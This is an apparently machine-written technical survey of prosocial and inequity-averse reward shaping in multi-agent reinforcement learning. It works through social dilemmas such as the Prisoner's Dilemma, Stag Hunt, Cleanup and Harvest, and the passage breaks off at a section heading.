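# Prosocial and Inequity-Averse Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

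## Social dilemmas, rewards and preferences about others

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favor the actions that brought more reward. When several agents learn in the same environment, each one's reward usually depends on what the others do, and agents that each pursue their own reward often end up with less than they could all have had. One remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer changes the training reward so that the agents learn to behave differently. The designer might add a small share of the others' rewards to each agent's own, or reduce an agent's reward when rewards become unequal. Economists were modeling preferences of this sort in people by the 1990s, and around 2017 researchers began to build them into agents that learn with deep neural networks.

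Reward shaping can make harmful behavior disappear during training, but it is much less clear whether the harmful strategy would return if the environment changed. Two agents can behave identically in one game and very differently in the next. Explaining why requires being precise about games, rewards, and what the word "harmful" applies to.

### Several learners in one environment

In the standard model of a single learner, the agent observes the state of its environment at each step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent's *policy* is the probability it assigns to each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99,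 a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

A *Markov game* extends this loop to N agents. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a discount factor, and a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state given the current state and every agent's action. The game is cooperative if all agents share one reward function, and competitive if their rewards always sum to zero. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive, and social dilemmas arise in them. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, which are also learning, so an action that was rewarded early in training may stop being rewarded later even though the rules haven't changed.

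Two concepts from game theory describe the behavior such agents might settle on. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy is *dominant* if it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. In a Markov game, a strategy is a whole policy. Neither concept guarantees a good outcome for any agent.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, divide the reward an agent learns from into two parts. *Extrinsic reward* comes from the environment, such as one point for eating an apple. *Intrinsic reward* is added inside the agent by the designer, and in this paper it depends on how others fare. Researchers usually judge a group by its collective return, the sum or average of all agents' extrinsic rewards, so an agent cannot improve the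 group's score merely by collecting intrinsic reward.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that the source of the added reward in reward shaping is often unexplained, and that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt the shaped reward. They prefer that agents sign contracts to hand over part of their real rewards. Their objection is much stronger when the agents belong to rival owners than when one developer trains all of them and can choose their rewards freely.

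### Fear and greed

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, start from one-shot games in which two players each cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe such a game. R is the reward when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff S. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when at least one of two reasons to defect is present:

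- *greed*, T > R: exploiting a cooperator pays better than cooperating with it;
- *fear*, P > S: mutual defection pays better than being the only cooperator.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both, and each equals 1 when R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 1. Players' only motive to defect is greed in Chicken and fear in the Stag Hunt.

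Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of policies, because a game that lasts a thousand steps has no single action that means "defect". They choose a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, play them against each other, and use the long-run payoffs as R, P, S and T. If the inequalities hold from some state of the game, the Markov game is a *sequential social dilemma*. Policies can be more or less cooperative, so the researcher has to choose a measure, such as how often an agent fires at others, and set a threshold between cooperating and defecting.

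Hughes and colleagues extend the definition to N agents. C(k) is an agent's reward for cooperating when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) is its reward for defecting. The game is a dilemma if each agent gets more from universal cooperation than from universal defection, C(N−1) > D(0), or from cooperating alone, C(N−1) > C(0), and if defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating for small k (fear), for large k (greed), or for both. Willis and colleagues object that this definition admits games in which the group's total reward is highest when some agents defect. Their stricter definition requires every act of cooperation to raise the group's total.

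Reducing a long game to four payoffs loses information. Leibo and colleagues found that a game about gathering apples and a game about hunting in a pack both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet some experimental changes encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other.

### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues built two games that researchers have since used repeatedly to study reward shaping. In both, five agents move around a grid that they can only partly see, and each agent gets one point for every apple it eats.

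*Cleanup* is a public goods dilemma, in which somebody must make a sacrifice to provide what everyone uses. Apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water. At each step, new waste appears in the water with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40 percent of it. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and stops at that saturation point. Every episode begins with the water saturated, so no apples grow until an agent removes some of the waste with its cleaning beam. Agents lose no points for firing the beam, but they can't collect apples while they are at the water, and the apples their work produces go to whoever is in the field.

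*Harvest* is a commons dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to deplete what all share. Apples regrow only near other apples. The chance that an empty spot regrows at a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it, counted along the grid:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait while they stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
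| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An agent cooperates by leaving an apple on the tree, which means giving up the point for picking it. This restraint achieves little if the next agent picks the same apple. A patch that loses its last apple stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

Both games also give every agent a *fining beam*. A hit takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, while a miss takes nothing. In total, one hit removes as much reward as 51 apples provide. Agents can use the beam to punish free-riders and over-harvesters, but they can equally use it to hurt anyone else.

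Hughes and colleagues checked that these games are social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect and measuring the payoffs. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking apples in thin patches. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. The resulting payoff curves had the shape required for a social dilemma.

Comparing results across papers requires some care because the rules vary. In the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam, and the penalty beam takes 50 points from its target and removes it from play for 25 steps. The version of Harvest in *Gossip Agents* (2026) has a time-out beam that temporarily suspends a rival. The games remain widely used. *SocialJax* (2025) collects nine sequential social dilemmas that run fast on graphics processors,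 and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) rebuilds Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Its version of Cleanup has fifteen visible types of waste, and dark waste must pass through two lighter shades before an agent can clear it. The effects of the cleaning tools also change between episodes without notice, so an agent that has only memorized what worked last time will presumably do badly.

### Putting a number on concern for others

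The economist Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, uses a simple way to write down a preference about others. A person's own payoff counts 1, and the other person's payoff carries a coefficient. Call that coefficient the *social weight*, w:

utility = own reward + w × other's reward

A positive w is prosocial (Levine says altruistic), zero is selfish, and a negative w is spiteful. Levine keeps w between −1 and 1, so that nobody cares more about another player than about themselves. Other papers use an equivalent mixture, (1 − s) × own reward + s × other's reward, where s is the *prosocial share* and w = s / (1 − s).

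In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, as Willis and colleagues describe it, a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other 3. Defecting instead of cooperating therefore changes a player's utility by 1 − 3w, whatever the other player does. This change is negative when w exceeds 1/3, so cooperation is then dominant. The table shows both players' utilities, with the first player's listed first, when both have the same weight.

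| Social weight | First player's choice | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| | Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| w = 0.5 | Cooperate | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 4 |
| | Defect | 4, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| w = −0.5 | Cooperate | 1.5, 1.5 | −2, 4 |
| | Defect | 4, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

At w = 0.5, cooperating earns half a point more than defecting in either column. At w = −0.5, defecting earns 2.5 points more than cooperating, compared with 1 point more for a selfish player.

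Willis and colleagues arrive at the same threshold from their contracts. Two players who exchange part of their winnings will both cooperate if each keeps less than 3/4 of its own. A player who keeps 3/4 and receives 1/4 of the other's winnings has a social weight of 1/3. In their three-player version, cooperating gives 1.5 points to each of the other two players, and each player can keep only 3/5 of its winnings, with 1/5 going to each partner. The weight per partner is still 1/3, but each player keeps less because it shares with two partners.

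The threshold depends on the game's payoffs. If defecting gained 2 points instead of 1, with the gift from cooperation still 3, cooperation would require w above 2/3. The agent that cooperated reliably at w = 0.5 would then defect, even though its preference had not changed. This is the simplest way a shaped agent can cooperate in training and go back to defecting elsewhere.

The threshold for cooperation also depends on the form of the utility. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) applies the weight to the logarithm of each payoff, so that a loss lowers utility more when it falls on someone who has little. It shows that mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium once the weight reaches (log T − log R) / (log R − log S). The formula needs positive payoffs. Adding one point to every payoff in the example gives a threshold of about 0.16,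 half of what the plain sum requires. Reaching this threshold does not rule out mutual defection, because cooperating with a partner who defects becomes the better choice only above a weight of about 0.76. Agents with a weight of 0.3 could therefore sustain mutual cooperation, but they could also get stuck in mutual defection.

The selfish and spiteful agents in the table both defect and each earn one point of extrinsic reward, so an observer of this game could not tell them apart. They differ once they have the fining beam. A hit changes the user's utility by −1 − 50w, so a selfish agent loses a point and will fire only if it expects to earn the point back later. Because a hit takes 50 points from the target and only one from the user, even a very mildly spiteful agent, with a weight just below −0.02, gains utility from every hit, whether or not anything follows from it.

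### What counts as spite

A fixed negative weight on another player's payoff is the simplest model of spite, but it describes people poorly. Levine's evidence comes largely from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split ten dollars and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders reject enough low offers that some of them must value the proposer's loss. But proposers come from the same population, and if everyone had a fixed weight, they would have demanded considerably more than they did. Levine therefore lets the weight depend on the opponent. A player with coefficient *a* who believes the opponent has coefficient *b* applies the weight (*a* + λ*b*) / (1 + λ), where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the opponent's character matters. With λ = 1, a mildly kind player at 0.2 who meets a nasty one at −0.6 applies a weight of −0.2 and is willing to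 give up some of their own payoff to hurt the opponent.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, use a definition wide enough for such cases. An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. "Intrinsic" here means "for its own sake", which is a different thing from the intrinsic reward that a designer adds. They list three kinds:

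- *Generalized spite* values the frustration of other agents' preferences in general.
- *Vengefulness*, or retributivism, values harm to agents that seem to have wronged the spiteful agent or broken a norm.
- *Group-specific spite* values harm to the members of a particular group.

Only generalized spite resembles a constant negative weight w, and it should be the easiest kind to notice. A vengeful agent may have a positive weight until another agent wrongs it, so its vengefulness never shows if no agent does so during training. Spite toward a particular group likewise doesn't show while that group is absent.

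An agent that punishes in order to deter is not spiteful under this definition, even if its punishments are severe. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be capable of deterrence, but they acknowledge that good tests to distinguish it from spite still have to be developed. Some shaping rewards come close to spite. *Disadvantageous inequity aversion*, for example, penalizes an agent when others earn more than it does, so it works like a negative social weight whenever the agent is behind. One can argue that such an agent harms others only to close the gap, but the target of the beam loses 50 points either way.

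Macé and colleagues care about preferences in particular because they expect them to be "stickier" than other behavior, since agents generally try to preserve what they want. If so, spite that emerged early in training, for instance because training selected whichever agent beat the others, might persist through a lot of later correction. The effects of an early intervention against spite might be equally lasting. They are not confident that such an intervention would work on a system whose goals had already gone wrong.

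### Act, strategy and preference

"Harmful" can describe a single act, a learned strategy or a preference. A harmful *act* lowers another agent's reward once, such as one hit with the fining beam. A harmful *strategy* is a policy that lowers others' reward, either as its aim or as a direct route to a higher score. A harmful *preference* is a preference for the other agent's loss itself.

Agents can learn strategies of this sort without any such preference. In Gathering, the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples that reappear after a set delay. Each can also fire a beam, which earns no reward but removes the other agent from play for a time after two hits. Although the agents learned only from their own apples, they became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, because an agent alone on the map gets every apple. They fired less where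 apples were plentiful. Similarly, *Gossip Agents* recounts earlier research on Harvest in which groups with a time-out beam eventually learned to sustain the apples by excluding rivals, without any voluntary restraint. Such a group would look cooperative if judged only by the state of its apples.

Shaping can change one of these without the others. Deleting the beam removes the act, but in the Harvest of *Gossip Agents* apples cannot regrow on a square where an agent stands, so an agent that gains from a rival's absence can still crudely obstruct the rival by standing in the right place. Preferences can also improve with no visible effect. If an agent's social weight rises from −0.5 to 0.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it defects exactly as before, because 0.2 is still below 1/3. A strategy can also include harmful acts that never occur. Macé and colleagues give the example of training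 that settles on cooperation backed by a threat to punish any defection forever. Since no agent defects, the punishment never happens, and nothing in training corrects its harshness.

Training an agent on a reward that includes w × other's reward also does not necessarily give it a preference about the other's reward. The formula determines which policies score well in training. A network might score well because it has learned to track how others fare or because it has learned to keep its beam off, and the two policies may earn the same reward in the training game. They behave differently only when keeping the beam off hurts someone or when harm takes a form the agent has not met before.

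Even then, the evidence can mislead in the other direction. An agent trained where apples are scarce might keep firing when they are plentiful because its training never required it to distinguish the two conditions. Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for each level of scarcity, so their results show which strategies training produces at each level, but not what a trained aggressive agent would do if apples became plentiful.

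## Rewarding the collective return: prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt

The most direct way to make an agent prosocial is to reward it during training for its partner's reward as well as its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on the mixture described earlier, (1 − s) × own reward + s × partner's reward, where s is the prosocial share. An agent values both rewards equally at s = 0.5 and ignores its own at s = 1. They tested this in games that selfish agents can play well but often don't, to find out whether a designer who controls only one of the two agents could still improve the result.

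### Beliefs and basins of attraction

In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Suppose that players who hunt together catch the stag and receive a reward of 2 each, a player who hunts alone is gored and receives −4, and a player who forages receives 1 whatever the other does. The table shows one player's utility, first when it is selfish and then when its prosocial share is one half.

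| Prosocial share | Player's choice | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | Hunt | 2 | −4 |
| | Forage | 1 | 1 |
| s = 0.5 | Hunt | 2 | −1.5 |
| | Forage | −1.5 | 1 |

Joint hunting and joint foraging are both Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the first. Their expectations of each other determine which one they reach. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's model, each player starts with a belief p, the probability that its partner will hunt, and picks the best action given that belief. It raises p after seeing its partner hunt and lowers p after seeing its partner forage.

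The selfish player expects 2p − 4(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p, the probability it assigns to its partner hunting, is at least 5/6. At s = 0.5 this threshold falls to 5/12. Hunting alone is now less bad, because the player's reward includes part of the partner's point from foraging, and foraging is now risky, because the player shares the loss if its partner hunts alone.

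If both players start above their thresholds, both hunt, each sees the other hunt, and their beliefs keep rising. If both start below, they settle on foraging in the same way. The *basin of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads there. When one player starts above its threshold and the other below, the hunter loses confidence while the forager gains it, and the result depends on who changes first. If every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely, the thresholds above give these chances:

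| Players | Both start by hunting | Both start by foraging | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| One selfish, one at s = 0.5 | 10% | 35% | 56% |
| Both at s = 0.5 | 34% | 17% | 49% |

Making one player prosocial halves the chance that the pair is stuck with foraging from the start. It does less to guarantee hunting, because the selfish partner must still believe there is at least a 5/6 chance that the other will hunt.

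Peysakhovich and Lerer prove the general result for any *generalized Stag Hunt*. Let h be the payoff for joint hunting, c the payoff for foraging while the partner hunts, m the payoff for joint foraging and g the payoff for hunting alone. The game qualifies if h > c ≥ m > g. The belief a player needs in order to hunt is then

p* = [(m − g) − s(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

Both c − g and the denominator are positive, so p* falls as s rises, and the basin of joint hunting grows with either player's share. The same holds in symmetric games with more than two strategies, provided that every pair of strategies forms a generalized Stag Hunt and both players choose the same strategy in every pure-strategy equilibrium.

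The required belief reaches zero at s = (m − g)/(c − g). A player with that share is willing to hunt whatever it expects its partner to do, and its partner can then learn to join it. In the example this happens only at s = 1, because m and c are equal. Two players at s = 0.5 who each expect the other to forage will therefore still forage.

With both players at s = 0.5, the halved threshold also makes hunting *risk dominant* in the example. Foraging is risk dominant when p* is above 1/2, and hunting is when p* is below 1/2 (a footnote in the paper has this the wrong way round). In many models of evolving populations, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run even if everyone would prefer the other.

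In the Stag Hunt, the prosocial reward only has to help the players find an equilibrium that already exists for selfish players. If the designer removed the extra reward, neither player would gain by abandoning the joint hunt, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma each would immediately gain by defecting.

### Why the share stops at one half

Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly consider shares up to 0.5 and use only 0 and 0.5 in their experiments, although the theorem might suggest making s as large as possible. When s is at most 0.5, an agent knowingly gives up reward only if its partner gains more than it loses, so the total rises. Above 0.5, the total can fall. At s = 0.8, for example, an agent would give up 3 points to give its partner 1.

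The problem also appears in the Stag Hunt itself. With s = 0.8, an agent needs to believe only that its partner will hunt with probability 1/6, so it will hunt if it puts that probability at 1/5. The pair's expected total is then −1.6, compared with 1 if the agent had foraged. A larger share enlarges the basin of attraction for joint hunting, but it also makes the agent hunt at worse odds while its partner is still learning.

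### From two players to a network

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the theorem on agents that learned by policy gradient, which adjusts a policy in the direction that raises expected reward. They kept the payoffs of 2 and 1 from the example and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did poorly when that payoff was low enough. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed joint hunting.

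Whether this result holds in larger groups depends on how the agents are connected. The next experiment placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action per round to play against all its neighbors. On a star network, where four agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. On a network that connected every agent to every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. Each selfish agent there has four neighbors and needs most of them to hunt, so one reliable hunter does little to reduce the risk of hunting.

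The *weak-link game* was even harder. Five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5. A player with effort e receives A × (lowest effort in the group) − e, where A sets how valuable the joint project is. For example, with A = 3, everyone gets 10 if all choose 5, but if one player drops to 0, the other four each lose 5. When A is above 1, it is an equilibrium for all players to choose the same effort level, whatever that level is.

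The prosocial agents in this game added the average of everyone's reward to their own. Over 100 repeated runs, groups still coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium, even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high. This is probably because extra effort benefits others only when it comes from the one player making the least effort. If another player is tied for the lowest effort, the extra effort is wasted for the whole group, so a prosocial agent has no more reason to supply it than a selfish one.

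### Learning to hunt on a grid

In a Markov game, agents have to discover the cooperative policy before they can choose it. Peysakhovich and Lerer built three games in which two agents move around a five-by-five grid, and adapted the Atari game Pong for a fourth. The agents' networks learned directly from the pixels. In each game, the researchers compared pairs of selfish agents, pairs of prosocial agents, and mixed pairs, and measured the reward of the agent they assumed the designer controls.

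- In *Markov Stag Hunt*, a plant is worth 1 point. An agent that meets the stag alone loses points, while two agents that step on it together get 5 each. The stag walks toward the nearest agent.
- In *Harvest*, which is a different game from the Harvest of Hughes and colleagues, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it. A mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, so the agents do best by waiting.
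- In *Escalation*, the agents earn 1 point each whenever they step together onto a marked square. If one breaks the streak, the game ends and the other loses points in proportion to its length.
- In *Escalation Pong*, both agents earn a point for each hit of the ball. An agent that lets the ball pass ends the game and costs the other agent more the longer the rally has lasted.

Agents trained for 200,000 episodes in the first two games, 500,000 in Escalation and 380,000 in Pong. Greater risk made coordination rarer. Prosocial rewards generally helped pairs coordinate, but they helped least in Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest at very high risk.

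A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt, where cooperation is harder to learn. In Harvest, an agent moving at random often picks a mature plant by accident, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the agent that the stag is chasing usually steps on it alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away before it has experienced a successful hunt. When both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to help the other.

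In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it because they reached it together by chance too rarely for the prosocial reward to reinforce cooperation. The same pair of equilibria can therefore be easy or hard to learn, depending on how partly trained agents tend to behave.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also list conditions under which being prosocial harms an agent. A selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt, the agent does better by playing selfishly. Finally, when an agent's actions barely affect others' rewards, adding those rewards to its own mostly adds noise, which slows learning. The noise becomes severe when a whole group shares its reward.

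### Lazy agents and misplaced credit

With two agents, s = 0.5 amounts to training both on their total. The equivalent for a larger group is a *team reward*, in which every agent receives the sum or average of all rewards and each social weight is 1. This removes all conflict of interest, but it also removes most of the information about who did what, which creates the *credit assignment* problem. As Du and colleagues explain, if one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, the agents can't tell from a single shared number which action helped.

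Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two problems with rewarding agents for the collective return. If each agent learns separately, it receives rewards caused by teammates it can't see, and may credit them to its own actions. If one learner controls all the agents, one agent may learn a useful policy while the other becomes "lazy". In their example, two soccer players train on their team's goals. Once one player shoots better, a shot by the weaker player usually lowers the team's reward, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

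Their remedy keeps the team reward but learns how to divide the credit. Each agent has a network that estimates a value for each of its actions from its own past observations. Training fits the sum of the agents' values to the team's reward. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, which also maximizes the sum.

They tested the method on seven two-player tasks with ten runs each. In Fetch, agents carry objects back to a drop point, earning the team 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each return. Each network learned to predict mainly its own agent's deliveries, although the environment never indicated which agent had earned the points. Across the tasks, value decomposition did much better than separate learners or a single central learner. But on the version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, an agent still became lazy unless the two networks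 shared their weights. *SocialJax* later found that value decomposition beat selfish training in several social dilemmas but did poorly in the harder ones, which it attributes to the method's restriction to a simple sum.

Hughes and colleagues declined to use joint utility, the group's total reward, as a baseline in their work on Cleanup and Harvest. Their main reason was that they wanted to explain how cooperation emerges among individuals, and using a team reward would assume the altruism they were trying to explain. They also cited the lazy-agent problem and argued that spurious rewards get worse as groups grow, that privacy may keep an agent from seeing what the others earn, and that agents trained on a group's reward come to depend too much on the partners they trained with.

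That is a good reason for a study of human cooperation, but it matters much less to a developer who only wants agents to cooperate. The claim that group reward is ineffective also looks too strong today. In *SocialJax*'s version of Cleanup, selfish agents earned nothing, while agents with a fully shared reward earned 970. Agents that shared less earned almost twice that.

### How much sharing is enough

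*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses its reward-sharing contracts to calculate how much reward agents must share to resolve a game's social dilemma. Such a contract has the same effect on an agent's choice of policy as a prosocial reward.

The Stag Hunt of Willis and colleagues pays 4 for joint hunting, 3 for foraging beside a hunter, 1 for joint foraging and 0 for hunting alone. Cooperation is dominant if players keep at most 2/3 of their rewards, a prosocial share of at least 1/3. Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula gives the same minimum share, (1 − 0)/(3 − 0). But the calculation of Willis and colleagues assumes that cooperation always raises the total. It does here, where hunting alone raises the total from 2 to 3, but not in the earlier example with a payoff of −4, where hunting alone lowers it from 2 to −3. In that example, even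 players who share everything equally, and so have no conflict of interest, may sensibly forage if they doubt each other.

The pattern of sharing matters as well as the amount. Suppose n players sit in a circle, each gains 1 point by defecting, and cooperating gives 3 points to only one neighbor. If each player shares equally with all the others, each can keep 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 3/5 with three players and 1/4 with ten. If each player instead pays only the neighbor whose action affects it, each can keep 3/4 regardless of the circle's size. Willis and colleagues find such arrangements with a linear program whose number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of players.

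In D3C, an earlier algorithm from Gemp and colleagues, the agents learn how much to share while they learn to play. Willis and colleagues point out that D3C balances the group's losses against the amount transferred, which can result in too little sharing. In its published experiments on multi-step games, D3C fell short of the best cooperative policies.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used training to look for the threshold in games too complicated to solve by hand, namely seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup. Agents first learned alone and were then joined by more and more selfish partners, until in Harvest they were stripping the trees bare. The researchers then raised the shared fraction in stages and looked for the point at which the groups recovered. They trained the agents for 18 million steps at each stage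 and did five runs per game.

In Harvest, the group's average total jumped from 295 when agents kept a third of their own reward to 540 when they kept 29%. Keeping 29% and splitting the rest among six others corresponds to a social weight of 0.4 on each of them. In Cleanup, the threshold was 25% kept, or a weight of 0.5. In one recorded Cleanup group, an agent cleaned full-time, ate no apples, and got its reward from its share of what the others picked.

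In both games, agents did best at the threshold rather than with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents which keep more of their own reward can better tell which of their actions led to it. When they trained new groups from agents that had never met a selfish partner, sharing slightly less than the threshold also led to cooperation, but more slowly. A group that has already learned to defect seems to need a stronger incentive to cooperate than one that hasn't.

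*SocialJax* tuned the social weight in nine games. The table gives the average return in five of them. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone, but mining the more valuable gold requires a group. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away. Some of the food in Mushrooms rewards only the eater, and some rewards other agents.

| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
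|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |

Some sharing helped in all nine games, but the best weight differed between games. Cleanup peaked at 0.5, in agreement with Willis and colleagues, although the results at 0.5 and 0.75 varied widely between runs. Gift Refinement needed full sharing, and Coop Mining needed very little.

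The two studies had different results on Mushrooms. Willis and colleagues found that sharing slightly reduced the total in their version, because agents that had learned in gradually growing groups already ate the mushrooms that benefit everyone. Eating these benefits even a selfish agent, since more of the same kind then grow and the other agents later eat those too. Agents trained without that preparation missed the delayed benefit and ate almost only the kind that rewards just the eater. The sharing in *SocialJax* may therefore compensate for a failure to learn rather than for a real conflict of interest, and the weight a game appears to need depends partly on how its agents were trained.

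The effect of a given weight also depends on the map's layout. *SocialJax* includes a version of Harvest in which walls divide the apples between two rooms. A weight of 0.25 raised the return there from 71 to 191, but on the open map, agents with the same weight did barely better than selfish ones.

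## Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

A prosocial agent gains whenever others gain, even when they are already much richer than it is. Other models of human preferences depend on comparison. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) shows that a single principle, that some people care about equity, can explain several puzzling findings. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain in pairs. They free-ride when contributions are voluntary, yet cooperate stably once they can punish free-riders, even though punishing is costly. In their model, the economic environment determines whether the fair or the selfish people dominate the outcome.

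Hughes and colleagues turned this preference into an intrinsic reward for learning agents and tested it in Cleanup and Harvest. Agents with this reward solved both games, but a different half of the preference was responsible in each.

### Envy and guilt in one formula

For a player i in a group of N, with reward rᵢ, Fehr and Schmidt's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

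Both sums run over all the other players j. The first adds up how far the player is behind everyone who has more, and α is the weight on this disadvantageous inequity, or envy. The second adds up how far the player is ahead of everyone who has less, and β is the weight on this advantageous inequity, or guilt. Dividing by N − 1 turns both sums into averages, so the penalties don't grow just because the group is larger.

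Suppose a player in a group of five earns 10, two others earn 20 each and two earn 4 each. The envy term is 5α and the guilt term is 3β. At α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the player loses 4 points to envy and 1.2 to guilt, which leaves a utility of 4.8.

Fehr and Schmidt argue that α is usually larger than β, because most people mind being behind more than being ahead. Evidence from later experiments is mixed. Fehr and Schmidt also keep β below 1. If a player who is ahead of everyone throws away one point, it loses that point, but its penalty for being ahead falls by β. With β above 1, the player would therefore destroy its own reward to reduce its lead.

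With two players, the formula reduces to a social weight that depends on which player has the higher reward. The richer player's utility is (1 − β) × own reward + β × other's reward, so β is that player's prosocial share. The poorer player's utility is (1 + α) × own reward − α × other's reward, which gives a negative social weight of −α / (1 + α).

Inequity aversion changes the Prisoner's Dilemma differently from a fixed prosocial weight. In the version used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, with no inequity in either case. If only one player defects, the defector's utility is 4 − 4β and the cooperator's is −4α. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once β reaches 1/4, which corresponds to the social weight of 1/3 found earlier. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any α and β because nobody wants to be the only cooperator, so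 the game becomes a kind of Stag Hunt. With β = 0.5 and no envy, a player will cooperate only if they believe the other has at least a 1/2 chance of cooperating. Adding envy of α = 1 raises this threshold to 5/6 because it lowers the utility of cooperating alone.

### Comparing running totals

The formula assumes that each player receives one payoff at the end. In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different times, so comparing them step by step would be misleading. If two agents take turns eating an apple every five steps, the one that eats is one point ahead on that step, although neither is doing better overall.

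Hughes and colleagues therefore give each agent a running total of recent rewards that fades with time. At each step t, agent j's smoothed reward, or trace, is

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a further constant that sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from its own reward at that step minus the envy and guilt penalties, which now compare traces:

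uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [α / (N − 1)] × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [β / (N − 1)] × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Smoothing distinguishes lasting differences in reward from temporary ones caused by timing. With γλ = 0.95, for example, the traces of the two turn-taking agents never differ by more than about 0.6 once the agents have settled into a regular pattern. If one agent eats an apple every ten steps and the other eats nothing, the gap stays between about 1.6 and 2.5.

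Smoothing also amplifies the effect of the weights. An apple stays in the trace for many steps and the agent receives a penalty at each of them, so a β that would be negligible in a one-shot game can be strong here. With γλ = 0.95, one apple adds 20 to the trace when summed over time. An agent with β = 0.05 that is ahead of everyone therefore loses about one point in total for eating it, which cancels the apple's reward.

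### What guilt did in Cleanup

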